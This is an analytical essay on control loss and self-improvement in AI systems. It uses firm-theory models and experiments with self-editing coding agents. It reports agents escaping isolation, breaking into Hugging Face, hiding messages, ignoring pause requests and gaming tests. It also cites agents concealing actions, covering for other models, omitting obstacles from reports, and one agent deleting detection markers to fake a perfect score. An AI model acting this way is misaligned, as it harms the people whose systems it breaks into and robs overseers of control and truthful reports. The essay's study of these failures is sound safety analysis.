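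Casado and Nagaraj (2026) go further, arguing in *The 50-year-old law that governed every software company just broke* that Brooks's law no longer holds because of AI. They say AI companies can spend huge sums with small teams because models improve more from added computing power than from added engineers. Casado is a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and the article relies partly on the firm's unpublished data. Their argument shows how a company can avoid needing a large group, which may matter more for self-improvement than easier coordination would. It doesn't show that large groups have become easier to coordinate.

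Better agents can also overcome a limit that more agents can't. If 10% of a job is sequential, a thousand agents can do it at most 9.9 times as fast as one. If every agent then becomes twice as fast, the sequential steps speed up too, and the job can be done up to 19.8 times as fast. Engelbart's team could improve its tools but not the speed of its members' thinking, whereas an AI system might improve both. But faster agents only speed up the steps they carry out themselves. If the sequential tenth of a 100-hour job is a training run that always takes ten hours, the job takes at least ten hours however fast the agents become.

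## Does control weaken through delegation when the agents are copies of one model?

Even when a message arrives intact, the recipient may not do what the sender wanted. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. The agent doing a job usually knows more about it than the principal who assigned it, and may have different goals. For example, a restaurant owner wants customers to come back, but a waiter near the end of a shift may just want them to leave.

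A large firm is a chain of these relationships. The owners rely on a chief executive, who relies on division heads, who rely on managers further down. Each step loses some of what the owners intended. Oliver Williamson's *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) used this loss to explain why firms don't grow without limit.

### Williamson's arithmetic

Williamson, an economist, defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. If that fraction, α, is the same at every layer, and there are *k* layers below the top, then:

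control at the bottom = αᵏ

If each layer carries out 90% of what the layer above intends, about 53% of the original intent remains after six layers. At 99% per layer, about 94% remains.

An invented example shows how this could limit a firm's size. Suppose every manager supervises five people, and a worker who did exactly what top management intended would produce $2 of value for each $1 spent on the worker and the worker's share of management costs. If 90% of control survives each layer, the $2 falls to $1.06 with six layers and $0.96 with seven. The firm makes the most profit with six layers and about 15,600 workers, and a seventh layer would make it lose money. If 99% survives each layer, the firm could keep adding layers profitably until it needed more workers than there are people on Earth.

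Managers can lose control even if everyone is honest. Williamson drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass a story or a picture along a line. In one experiment, eighteen people each copied the previous person's drawing, and by the end an owl had become a recognizable cat. As a firm grows, its chief executive also has to trade detail for breadth, because nobody can know a firm of ten thousand people as well as a firm of fifty. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes Williamson's conclusion that control loss would exist even if subordinates fully shared their superiors' objectives, so giving every worker the same goals can't fully prevent it.

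It is less clear whether the loss has to limit a firm's size. Calvo and Wellisz (1978) found that the loss sets no limit if employees can't tell when someone is monitoring them, but may set one if they can. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this result because they think it needs implausible extra assumptions. The disagreement matters for AI because a company can record everything an agent does and check a random sample without warning it.

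Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also think that control loss gets worse over time. They simulated a boss and a completely honest worker who slightly misunderstand each other. A boss with a slightly wrong picture of the work asks slightly wrong questions, gets less useful answers, and then gives worse orders. In eight of ten runs of 100 decision periods, control collapsed suddenly and at an unpredictable time. It collapsed in the other two when they ran for longer. But control collapsed only when they assumed that answers get disproportionately worse as the questions do. When answers worsened in proportion to the questions, control varied without collapsing. The simulation shows how small errors could compound, but not that they do so in real firms.

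### Measured work and office politics

So far the lost intentions have been random noise. In real firms, people also depart from their instructions in predictable directions.

When a firm delegates work, effort can shift towards whatever the firm measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use the example of paying teachers by their students' test scores. Teachers may work harder, but they may also neglect what the test doesn't cover, such as curiosity and clear writing. A factory worker paid by the piece may produce more while neglecting quality or wearing out the machine. In their model, the harder it is to measure one part of a job, the weaker the rewards should be for other parts that compete for the worker's attention. A fixed wage can therefore be better than a bonus even when the firm can measure output well. The firm can also reduce the problem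 by putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another.

People also try to influence their superiors. Suppose head office has to close one of two factories and needs information from their managers, who both want to keep their jobs. Milgrom and Roberts (1988) showed that such staff have a rational incentive to manipulate what they report. The firm makes worse decisions and also loses the time its staff spend on persuasion. It can respond by limiting access to decision-makers, making decisions that favour those who do productive work, or paying people to concentrate on their jobs. In Milgrom and Roberts's analysis, an efficient firm uses pay only as a last resort.

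In a chapter of Alt and Shepsle's *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (1990), the same two economists used the term "influence costs" for both these losses and the cost of preventing such behaviour. A firm that stops its managers from lobbying head office may also stop them from passing on important information.

### Why copies might be easier to control

Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* claims that a firm staffed by copies of one AI would have no principal-agent problem among its workers. He imagines replacing Google's 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. In his scenario, every manager would want only the company's success and would have the judgement to see what it required.

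There is a good case that delegating to copies avoids some of the control problems firms have with people. A copy has no separate career, so it can't win a promotion by exaggerating its department's results. Hadfield and Koh (2025) also note in *An Economy of AI Agents* that people tend to dislike work, whereas developers may be able to design AI agents that don't shirk. A firm could then do without much of the monitoring it needs for people.

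An AI firm could also have fewer layers. If each manager supervises eight people, a firm of 200,000 needs six layers below the top. If an AI manager with enough computing power could supervise 450 agents, the firm would need only two. Control at the bottom would then rise from 53% to 81%, assuming each layer retains 90% of the control held by the layer above, without any agent becoming more obedient. The firm could also send the original instruction, word for word, to every agent at every layer. Agents might still interpret it differently, but errors would no longer build up as each layer passed on its own version.

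Developers can also test a copy more thoroughly than an employer can test a person. Shulman (2010) developed this idea in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* for emulations, programs that would mimic a human brain closely enough to do a person's job. Every copy made from one saved emulation would start with the same motives and loyalties. Its owners could put copies through staged situations, observe the software directly, and then use fresh copies of the version they had tested, with no memory of the tests.

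Shulman also addressed the worry that experience would change the copies. A fresh copy from the same saved state would replace each one after a short period of work, before its values had time to drift. He used "superorganism" for a group of emulations whose members would accept deletion for the sake of the group's aims, and he expected such groups to outcompete emulations that cared mainly about themselves.

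Language models already come close to this arrangement, because their weights usually stay fixed while people use them. Starting a new session restores the original model, and the old agent doesn't have to agree to be deleted. However, the reset is incomplete if agents can leave notes for later agents. Hadfield and Koh mention a safety test in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to leave hidden notes for future instances of itself.

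*Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply by Robin Hanson, raises a problem that matters more for self-improvement. Copies that do different jobs adapt in different ways, and what they learn may be hard to merge into one mind. If a firm keeps replacing them with the same saved version, it prevents drift but also throws away their adaptations. The version with the best average performance across all jobs may also be worse at each job than a specialist. For its improvements to compound, a firm would have to keep some of what its copies learned and then check whether their goals had changed too. Hanson thought that finding and removing such differences could be quite expensive.

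Hanson agreed that copies of one well-trained worker would share values somewhat more easily. He doubted that this would improve coordination very much, since agents with identical values can still coordinate badly.

### The same weights can behave differently

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 accidentally tested these ideas. During internal tests of computer security skills, AI agents got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), copies of a single unreleased model did most of this. The copies were meant to work separately but found a way to leave one another messages.

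The copies behaved differently from one another. Some divided up the work, and some set aside their own tasks to collect things that might be useful to the group. Others got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. Some declined to take part, writing that the activity was unethical, and some acted to stop a transfer of private data. One agent stopped because it recognized that its next step was unauthorized, then continued after another agent without the authority to approve the step posted a go-ahead.

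These agents had the same weights, but having different tasks and reading different messages was enough to make them reach opposite decisions. This also shows how a group can weaken a principal's control even if no member begins with a rival goal, because agents can pick up goals from each other.

*Control loss and Fayol's gangplanks* shows that ties between colleagues in a human hierarchy can instead limit control loss. The management theorist Henri Fayol used the word "gangplanks" for these ties between people at the same level. Their effect depends on whether superiors can maintain their influence over their immediate subordinates despite the influence of colleagues. At OpenAI, however, messages from other agents sometimes outweighed the instructions that came with the task.

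The setting also made a large difference. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during this kind of evaluation. That tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual scaffold and standing instructions. So α doesn't depend on the weights alone, and a developer who measures it in one setting can't assume the value will hold in another. The result is also encouraging, because no employer can make a workforce a hundred times less likely to break a rule by changing its standing orders.

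The agents also chased a measure without having wages or careers. OpenAI says that attempts to cheat on the tests were a main cause of the incident. Many agents already had the required answer, but their reasoning suggested that they expected the scoring program to check how they had found it as well. They kept going, in many cases for days, though OpenAI's version of the program made no such check. In training, reward shapes a model's behavior partly as pay shapes an employee's. OpenAI found that training had reinforced related shortcuts in a run that contributed to this model. Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem can therefore arise even when the agents are not human.

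### Are groups of agents worse than single agents?

An agent can exceed its instructions while working alone. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around limits on its access to data or submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal effects outside the company. According to Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of some more serious security incidents, each involved a single instance of Claude, which never tried to coordinate with other agents. The models took harmful steps only while trying to solve their assigned exercises, and in some cases they tried to stop the task.

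Unlike a lazy employee, who does too little, these agents did too much. That is also control loss in Williamson's sense, because a principal's intentions include limits that nobody thinks to write down. Hadfield and Koh compare the problem to an incomplete contract. A developer can't specify a reward for every situation a model might face, just as an employer can't list every situation for an employee. Employees fill many of the gaps with shared norms, which developers would have to find a way to build into a model.

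The OpenAI incident suggests that contact between agents can weaken control further, since the agents pooled discoveries that none of them had made alone. But it wasn't a controlled experiment. Most of the agents behind it used a very large amount of reasoning, often on tasks that may have been impossible. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that persistent might have broken rules even without contact. Comparing the incident with Anthropic's cases can't isolate the effect of contact either, because the models, tasks and safeguards all differed.

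A fair test would give the same model the same tasks with and without a way to contact its copies, then count how often agents exceeded their instructions. Experiments on groups of agents have mostly counted finished tasks instead. They do show some signs of control loss between copies. In CooperBench, for example, paired programming agents broke promises to each other about what they would write, although this is unreliability rather than disobedience.

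### What reaches the top

Managers also lose control when they don't hear about problems. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that the two models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent substantially reduced these omissions.

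One missing file matters little, but omissions compound with each layer of delegation, as lost intentions do. The factory managers in Milgrom and Roberts hide bad news to save their jobs. An AI agent may omit bad news without that motive, but whoever is at the top is just as badly informed.

Some omissions do look more like concealment. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 cases in which an agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope and acted to avoid detection. Case studies on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describe agents that altered records or mislabelled transcripts, and include protecting another model among the motives. Such protection would be a particular problem in Patel's firm, where copies would supervise copies. Removing personal ambition wouldn't help much if a supervisor covered for the agents it was supposed to check.

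The reports from OpenAI and Anthropic also depend on what each company notices and decides to publish, so the public record is a poor guide to how often agents misbehave. In September 2026 the Israeli news outlet Calcalist reported that OpenAI had discussed another incident publicly only after Reuters revealed it. OpenAI then said that it needed to expand its disclosure practices.

### One flaw in every copy

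Patel's claim covers only relationships inside the firm. He concedes that the principal-agent problem between AI managers and human shareholders would get worse, because the managers would know everything about the business while the shareholders would know no more than they do now. The same gap in knowledge exists between a model and its developer.

We can add this step to Williamson's formula. Suppose training gives a model 90% of what its developer intended, and copies then delegate to one another through six layers at 99% each. Control at the bottom is 0.90 × 0.94, or about 85%, compared with 53% in the human firm. Most of the remaining loss comes from training, and better cooperation between the copies can't recover that part, because they would be cooperating on something the developer didn't intend.

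The loss of control would also take a different form, because copies can all make the same mistake. If each of a thousand employees has an independent 10% chance of misunderstanding an order, about a hundred will get it wrong and the rest may notice, but if a thousand copies with the same information share a flaw, all of them may get it wrong. Hadfield and Koh warn that correlated mistakes don't average out. They cite the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, which wiped out about $1 trillion in fifteen minutes and was probably made worse by automated trading.

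Shared flaws also weaken supervision. Suppose a reviewer misses a certain kind of fault 10% of the time. Five reviewers whose misses are independent would all miss it once in 100,000 cases, while five copies with the same blind spot and the same information could all miss it once in ten. A firm can reduce this risk by using reviewers from a different model or by giving reviewers different evidence, but it gives up some of the uniformity that made copies attractive.

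Flaws are easier to fix when the agents are copies of one model. Once developers find and correct a flaw, they can replace every copy with the corrected version, whereas an employer has to retrain people one at a time. Whether copies are safer than people therefore depends a great deal on how soon someone outside the group notices their flaws.

### From layers to generations

A model that helps to train its successor is also delegating. It helps determine what the next model does by writing training code, producing data or judging answers, rather than by giving orders. According to Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, staff use the model heavily for coding and data generation. The report also considers the risk that an AI might alter the results of safety research, though Anthropic doesn't believe that this model has dangerous coherent goals.

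The same arithmetic applies if each generation passes on only part of what the developers intended, so a step in this table can be either a layer or a generation.

| Share kept at each step | Left after 6 steps | Left after 20 steps | Left after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 12% | less than 0.01% |
| 99% | 94% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.4% | 98% | 90% |

A firm rarely needs more than a few layers of management, but recursive self-improvement has no obvious last generation. Delegation that is reliable enough for a firm could therefore be too unreliable for a long line of models. A loss of 1% per step hardly matters over six layers, but over a hundred generations it removes most of the original intentions.

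The errors accumulate only if each model gets its goals from the one before. Bartlett's owl became a cat because each person saw only the previous drawing. If all eighteen had copied the original, the last drawing would probably have been about as good as the first. Developers could similarly train and test every generation against the same human-written description of what they want. If each model captured 90% of that description, the hundredth would too.

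In practice, a correction may recover only some of the lost control. Suppose each generation keeps 90% of its predecessor's control, and an outside check then restores half of all the control lost so far. Control settles at about 91%. If the check restores only a tenth, control settles at about 53%. Regular correction, even when weak, can therefore keep control from declining indefinitely, but control may still settle at too low a level.

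Developers can't repair a loss that their tests don't detect. If each generation loses 1% of the original intentions that remain, and no test reveals it, about 37% will be left after a hundred generations. Selection could make this worse, because developers who keep whichever model scores best may favour one that has learned to pass the tests over one that shares their aims, the same problem as with the teachers discussed earlier.

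A check by the previous model is also not really independent. As AI does more of a laboratory's research, it may write the tests, run them and summarize the results. A flaw passed from one generation to the next could then prevent both from detecting it.

OpenAI's incident shows how goals can drift during the training of a single model. During a training run that contributed to the model behind the incident, agents increasingly probed the systems around them and shared information without permission. Staff saw some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand how significant it was. OpenAI also had a check outside the agents, software that monitored its models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on the evaluations involved. The company later concluded that the monitor's current version would have alerted the security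 team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

Competition may discourage such corrections. Shulman described owners who run experiments on thousands of copies and use the most productive as the template for the next generation. He warned that competition could force everyone to adopt a change that made emulations more productive, even if it was more likely to alter their values. Patel hopes that profits and losses would keep AI firms in touch with reality, as they do for firms today, but a market penalizes only drift that loses money.

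Drifting goals wouldn't necessarily stop a line of models from becoming more capable. A successor could be better at research while caring less about what its developers wanted, so losing control threatens the developers more directly than it threatens further improvement. It slows improvement mainly when someone reacts to it. After the July incident, OpenAI put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold and reported significant delays to its research. A model with lasting goals of its own might also hesitate. If it expected its successor to keep only 90% of those goals, it might prefer to wait until it could build one that kept more.

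## Can an AI system that rewrites its own code escape the risks of change?

A firm that changes its core has no spare copy with the old structure to fall back on if the new one fails. Changing a program can be less risky, because its developer, or the program itself, can edit a copy and delete it if it doesn't work.

### Why good firms don't multiply

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern Branwen asks why some corporations stay much more efficient than others for years, yet the best ones don't clone themselves and take over one industry after another. Evolution needs variation, selection and replication. Firms vary a lot, and the market selects among them, but they can't replicate. A bacterium divides into two nearly identical cells, whereas a company spun off from a corporation may have none of what made its parent good.

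Branwen suspects that a firm may not even be able to replicate itself over time, which would explain why so many become sluggish. The experience of the Indian weaving plants, which lost half their new practices in nine years, is consistent with this.

Bankruptcy is also little evidence of which decisions mattered, because a firm makes millions of them and then either survives or doesn't. Good decisions would still become more common among survivors over time, but they could build up only if new firms copied them accurately.

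The argument goes too far if it means that nothing about a firm can spread, since hotel and restaurant chains use manuals to reproduce their branches thousands of times. But a manual mostly covers routine work. For improvement to compound, the ability to think of better routines would have to spread, and that ability is much harder to write down.

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel uses Branwen's argument and calls the ability to evolve the most profound difference between AI firms and human ones. A firm made of software could make a hundred copies of its best AI executive, give each $100 million and send each into a different industry, which nobody can do with Elon Musk. It could also copy its staff, culture and institutional knowledge, but a cloned firm would still have to win its own customers and obtain its own licences.

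### Twenty copies instead of one

To see how much copying changes the risk, suppose 80% of possible changes break a system. This is far worse than anything in the studies of real firms, but it makes the contrast clear. A firm would have a 20% chance of surviving one change and about a one in ten million chance of surviving ten in a row.

Suppose a developer makes twenty copies of a program and edits each one differently. If each edit independently has an 80% chance of breaking its copy, the chance that at least one copy works is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 98.8%. On average, four work. If none does, the developer still has the original and has lost only a round of work.

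This assumes that copies take few resources to make, that a broken copy does no harm during testing, and that the edits fail independently. If all twenty edits rest on the same mistaken idea, they may fail together, and the chance that at least one works falls back towards 20%.

Above all, the calculation assumes a sound test. Once there are enough copies, improving the test helps far more than making extra copies. Suppose the test passes every working copy but also 5% of the broken ones. In an average round, 4 working copies and 0.8 broken ones pass, so one in six passing copies is broken. Making 2,000 copies instead of 20 doesn't change that fraction. If the developer adopts one passing copy at random in each of ten rounds, the chance that all ten edits are sound is only 16%. If the test passes only 0.1% of broken copies, that chance rises to 96%.

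### How the Darwin Gödel Machine edits itself

A proof would be the perfect test of whether a system should rewrite its code. In *Goedel Machines*, Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was worthwhile. In theory, such rewrites are the best possible within the limits of what the program can prove. But nobody can prove in practice that a new search tool, for example, will help a coding agent, because that depends on how the agent's underlying model uses it.

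Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a trial. Their system starts with a single coding agent, made of a language model with fixed weights and a very simple scaffold. The agent can run commands and view files, but it can change an existing file only by overwriting the whole thing. Each round then goes like this:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions.
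2. A second model reads the record of a task the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that improvement to a copy of its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child tries ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries more, and the strongest children get the longest tests.
5. The system adds the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent. It discards the rest.

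The chance of picking a version as a parent is proportional to this weight:

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(score − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + number of working children)

A version that solves 50% of its tasks and already has four working children has a weight of 0.1. One that solves 20% and has no working children has a weight of about 0.047, so the system picks it nearly half as often as the first. The system mostly picks strong versions, but a weak one always has some chance of being picked.

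After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software projects. On the tasks used in the search from Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14% to 38%. Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed or changed.

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot | Children that could still edit code (SWE-bench) |
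|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50% | 38% | 51.3% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39% | 28% | 32.5% |
| Always edits the best version | 39.7% | 30% | not given |
| Always edits the latest working version | 23% | 14% | 32.5% |

Even in the full system, nearly half the child agents had lost the basic ability to edit code. An agent that made such changes to its only copy would have about a one in 800 chance of keeping that ability through ten changes.

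The last row matters most for the comparison with firms because it shows that rollback doesn't prevent gradual damage if it responds only to collapse. That version went back to the previous agent whenever a child could no longer edit code. It still made almost no progress, because it kept any child that could edit at all, and each poor change made the next improvement harder.

An archive does more, because it lets the search abandon a bad line of versions and return to an older one. The search can also keep building on a version that looks bad at first. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their own parents. A firm can seldom survive performing worse for long while it tries to improve, whereas keeping a weak version in an archive takes only disk space.

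The second row tests whether the system became better at improving itself. Gains tapered off quickly when the original agent made every edit. When improved agents made the edits, the final score was eleven points higher and fewer child agents were broken. The evidence that practice makes change safer was ambiguous for firms, but it looks fairly good here. However, the full run cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for the run with a fixed editor, so extra spending may explain part of the gap.

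The improvements were modest. The agent gained a tool that replaced a chosen piece of text in a file, and later versions made several attempts at a task and picked the best. Some of the gains carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the evolved scaffold scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, against 19% for the starting one. On Polyglot, it scored only about one point higher than the starting scaffold with the same model.

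### Choosing parents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine treats a high score as a sign that a version will be good at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that this sign is weak. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation between a version's score and the best result among its descendants was 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot, where 1 would be perfect prediction.

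Their own system scores a version by the results of its whole family. Suppose each version attempts 60 tasks. Version A solves 30 and its two children solve 20 and 22, while version B solves 24 and its two children solve 30 and 33. A's family has solved 40% of its tasks and B's has solved 48%, so the system is more likely to edit B next. The correlation between the score and later success rose to 0.78 and 0.63. This comes closer to selecting for the ability to improve, although a family can also do well because the children inherited a good tool.

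*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changed the evidence an agent sees before each edit to its own code. Earlier systems usually showed the agent one failed attempt. This system can also show it two of its own attempts at different tasks, or how an agent from another branch attempted the same task. The agent can then work out what the other one did better and build that into its own code. A firm does something similar when it studies a rival, but it rarely gets a complete record of the rival's work.

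The table compares these systems with SICA, an earlier agent that edits its own code. SICA's scores come from *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026). All the scores are on subsets of SWE-bench.

| System | Version it edits next | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | The best so far | 17% | 53% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Any, favouring high scores and few children | 20% | 50% |
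| Huxley-Gödel Machine | One whose family does well | 40% | 56.7% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | One whose family does well | 68.3% | 78.3% |

The systems used different models, so the last column isn't a ranking. In direct comparisons, most of the differences are small. The Huxley system beat the Darwin system by 56.7% to 53.3%, or two tasks out of 60, though Huxley used less than half the computing time. The Mendel system beat the Huxley system by three tasks, and its lead on Polyglot was much clearer, at 93% to 78%.

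Before any editing, the Mendel system's agent already scored well above what the Darwin system reached after 80 rounds. Most of that difference probably comes from a newer model that somebody else trained, so these agents depend on outside progress much as Engelbart's team did.

Other successors make more of the process editable. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which evolves a reviewer alongside the coding agent. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the agent rewrite the procedure that produces its improvements, which the Darwin system had kept partly fixed. Their agents added a lasting memory and a record of past performance. An improver evolved on paper reviewing and robotics was still useful for grading mathematics. The agents had become better at improving, but the researchers write that their results don't yet establish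 self-accelerating improvement. In their main experiments, people still fixed the model, the tests and the rule for choosing parent agents.

### When self-editing levels off

A September 2026 paper, *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, explains when this kind of process has to slow down. If quality has a fixed maximum, total future gains can't exceed the distance left to that maximum. An agent that scores 60% can improve by five points at most eight times before it reaches 100%. Over enough rounds, the gains must shrink towards zero.

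The paper assumes that fixed weights impose such a maximum, but distinguishes it from what the agent can achieve with its current tools. If those tools stay the same, the agent uses up the changes it can make and its gains shrink. Writing new tools may make more changes possible, and its gains could then hold steady or even grow for a while. In the paper's example, an agent writes and keeps a script for running tests in isolation, so in later rounds it can check fixes that it couldn't check before.

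Fixed weights therefore guarantee that improvement eventually stops, but not that it slows steadily before then. The result doesn't show how much improvement is possible before that point, which matters most to anyone worried about a sudden jump in ability. New tools don't guarantee faster progress either, since each may add less than the last.

The evidence so far is consistent with improvement levelling off, but doesn't explain why it would. When two Claude models revised their solutions to 55 programming problems over several rounds, their average gains fell from 9.7 to 3.3 points for one model and from 15.6 to 2.9 for the other. But the trial stopped work on each problem once it was solved, so later rounds included only the harder ones. The paper also found that the amount of code changed declined over the course of real AI-assisted work sessions. It found a similar decline in 9,395 sessions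 from before AI tools existed, perhaps because most editing starts with big changes and ends with small ones.

The authors have proposed, but not run, an experiment that would settle more. It would keep the model fixed and compare four scaffolds: one with no tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search code, and one that can write new tools and keep them. If the hypothesis is right, only the last could rise above a plateau during a run.

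Benchmarks are poorly suited to detecting unlimited growth because their scores are capped. An agent that scores 93% on Polyglot can gain only seven more points, however capable it becomes. The argument also assumes that quality has a maximum, which may not be true of open-ended work such as research.

### Damage that a test misses

In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a very long input, the model sometimes wrote that it had run a program and that all the tests had passed, when it had run nothing. The researchers added markers to the record of every real tool use. Markers in the model's own text showed that it was imitating a tool instead of using one. They scored each agent, up to 2, on how well it avoided this.

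One agent improved without cheating and scored 1.67. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two edits because it had removed the markers the detector relied on, so the model could still invent results without being detected. The researchers had told the agent not to change the markers and had hidden the checking code from it. They found that this kind of cheating was more common when they left the code visible.

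Any system that kept the highest scorer would have kept the cheat. This is worse than the 5% error in the earlier calculation, which treated the test's mistakes as random, because an agent that looks for high scores will tend to find those mistakes. The research system AIDE² has some protection because it keeps a rewrite only after it passes a hidden evaluation.

Hidden tests can't detect damage to something they don't measure, though. Liu and colleagues took a scaffold that the Huxley system had evolved on Polyglot and tested it on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of problems in larger programs. The scaffold had gained 27 points on Polyglot, but it scored 13.3% on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 16.7% for the starting scaffold. The drop is small enough to be due to chance, but the large gain on Polyglot brought no visible gain on the harder problems.

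Tests can also reject good work. *Audit the Scaffold* reports that 23 of 50 solutions known to be correct failed its own scoring program because of faults in the scorer. A self-editing agent with a test like that would throw away many good changes.

Branwen's essay helps explain the trade-off between fast and reliable feedback. Bankruptcy is slow, wasteful and uninformative, but it is a real measure of whether a firm can support itself. A benchmark takes only hours, but its result may be wrong. If AI firms rely on profits and losses to correct them, as Patel hopes, part of their improvement would still have to wait for customers to respond.

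### Changes that nobody can undo

Rolling back a program restores its earlier code but doesn't undo what the program has already done. An AI system that sent out wrong bills, as Xerox did in 1999, could restore its old billing code in a second, but customers would still have the wrong bills. In a more serious case, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and rolling back the agents would not have undone the break-in.

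The experiments with self-editing agents mostly avoid this problem. In their theoretical analysis, Wang and colleagues assume that every trial is repeatable, so an agent's chance of solving a task doesn't depend on what happened before. That assumption is reasonable for a programming exercise, where the tester can reset the files and start again, but not for a merger or a product launch.

The Mendel system ran in sealed containers with no network access, and its agents could read the host computer's files but not change them. Its developers warn that a bad edit can persist in descendants. If such an agent had access to live systems or outside storage, unintended changes could spread in ways that are hard to trace or reverse.

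So copying protects a system best when it can test a change realistically in isolation. That is easy with a new text-editing tool but harder with a new way of dealing with customers, suppliers or rivals, because the result depends partly on how they react.

### Does old software become harder to change?

Even if every edit is safe, the edits may gradually make a system harder to improve. Hanson has long argued that systems which adapt to one context become more fragile and harder to adapt to another. He sees this in brains, species, product designs and software. In his blog post *Why Does Software Rot?*, he answers a critic of this idea, the computer scientist Daniel Lemire.

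Lemire's counterexamples are Linux and Apache. Linus Torvalds wrote the first Linux kernel, the central part of an operating system, for personal computers with Intel's 386 chip. Linux now runs much of the internet and is the basis of Android, and Lemire reckons it has become thousands of times more flexible. Apache has long been one of the main programs for running websites, and its name plays on "a patched server". Start-ups build on such programs cheaply, whereas they would have to rewrite them first if old software became rigid. Lemire thinks programmers often start again because writing code is more fun than reading it. But he accepts that hasty changes without tests or documentation leave software that people are afraid to touch.

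Hanson replies by separating architecture from content. Content is whatever people can add or change without disturbing the rest of the system, and architecture is everything else. The more content people fit to an architecture, the harder the architecture is to change. In his view, Linux and Apache lasted because their architecture suited a stable problem and never had to change much. When a problem needs a different architecture, people usually have to start again, and he thinks they do so too often for it to be just a preference.

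I think Lemire shows that software can keep working through decades of change, which most firms don't manage. But he chose two of the most successful programs ever written, so we learn little from them about the many that people abandoned. Hanson's reply also has a weakness, because if we call a part "content" whenever someone changes it easily, no example could count against him. The "core" of a firm raised the same problem, and counting the forced changes in advance would help here too.

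An archive of earlier versions lets self-editing agents partly escape rigidity. If a line of versions becomes rigid, the search can branch from an ancestor that had adapted less. The new branch loses the later improvements, though, and every version still descends from the same starting design. The Darwin system also can't edit its archive or its rule for choosing parents, so those parts stay fixed however much the agents change.

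A more capable agent might also make it easier to start again. People put up with an old architecture partly because a rewrite can take a team years. If agents could do it in a few days, an entrenched architecture would be much less of a problem. They would still have to find out what the old program did, including any forgotten rules that nobody wrote down.

Hanson doubts that indefinite self-improvement will be so easy. In another post on Overcoming Bias, he suggests that people who imagine an eternal, endlessly improving mind haven't thought enough about this kind of decay. He allows one clear exception: generalist species seem to have stayed adaptable over an immense time even though their members age and die. His best guess is that decay has no easy remedy, and that evolution has prevented it at the species level only through large, continuing sacrifices.

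### Versions, lineages and operators

Hanson's exception shows why the definition of death matters. When a version of an agent dies, a file stops working. The Darwin system lost about half of its new versions this way and still improved.

A lineage ends when none of its versions can be developed further. In the Huxley comparison, SICA ran into repeated errors after using 45% of its budget on SWE-bench, because its requests had become too long for the model to process. Keeping an archive of versions makes this less likely, unless every branch has inherited the same flaw.

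The operator is the company or laboratory that runs the system. It can fail even if every version is safely backed up, for example if a bad release drives away its customers or if testing costs more than the improvements bring in. The studies of newspapers, airlines and carmakers measured something close to this kind of failure. In a firm the three are hard to separate, because the firm is its own operator and has only one current version. With software they are separate, so an operator can lose thousands of versions in testing without being in danger itself.

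The danger returns when the operator puts a version to use. The operator can limit it by releasing each version to a few users first, but waiting for their results slows the next round. Rapid self-editing also makes a rare disaster more likely in any given period. Suppose each released edit had a one in a thousand chance of ruining the operator. A firm that made one change this risky every three years would probably never make a fatal one. A system that released ten a day would have a 63% chance of releasing at least one fatal edit within a hundred days. For the system to face no more risk per year than the firm, each edit would have to be about 11,000 times safer.

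## What limits a model that changes its own weights?

Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors, a model that could improve its own weights would not depend on somebody else to train a better one.

But weights are much harder to edit than code. A programmer who wants to change how a program sorts a list can find the sorting function, rewrite it and check which other parts use it. In a neural network, each skill depends on many weights and each weight contributes to many skills, so a change that improves one skill can damage another that seems unrelated.

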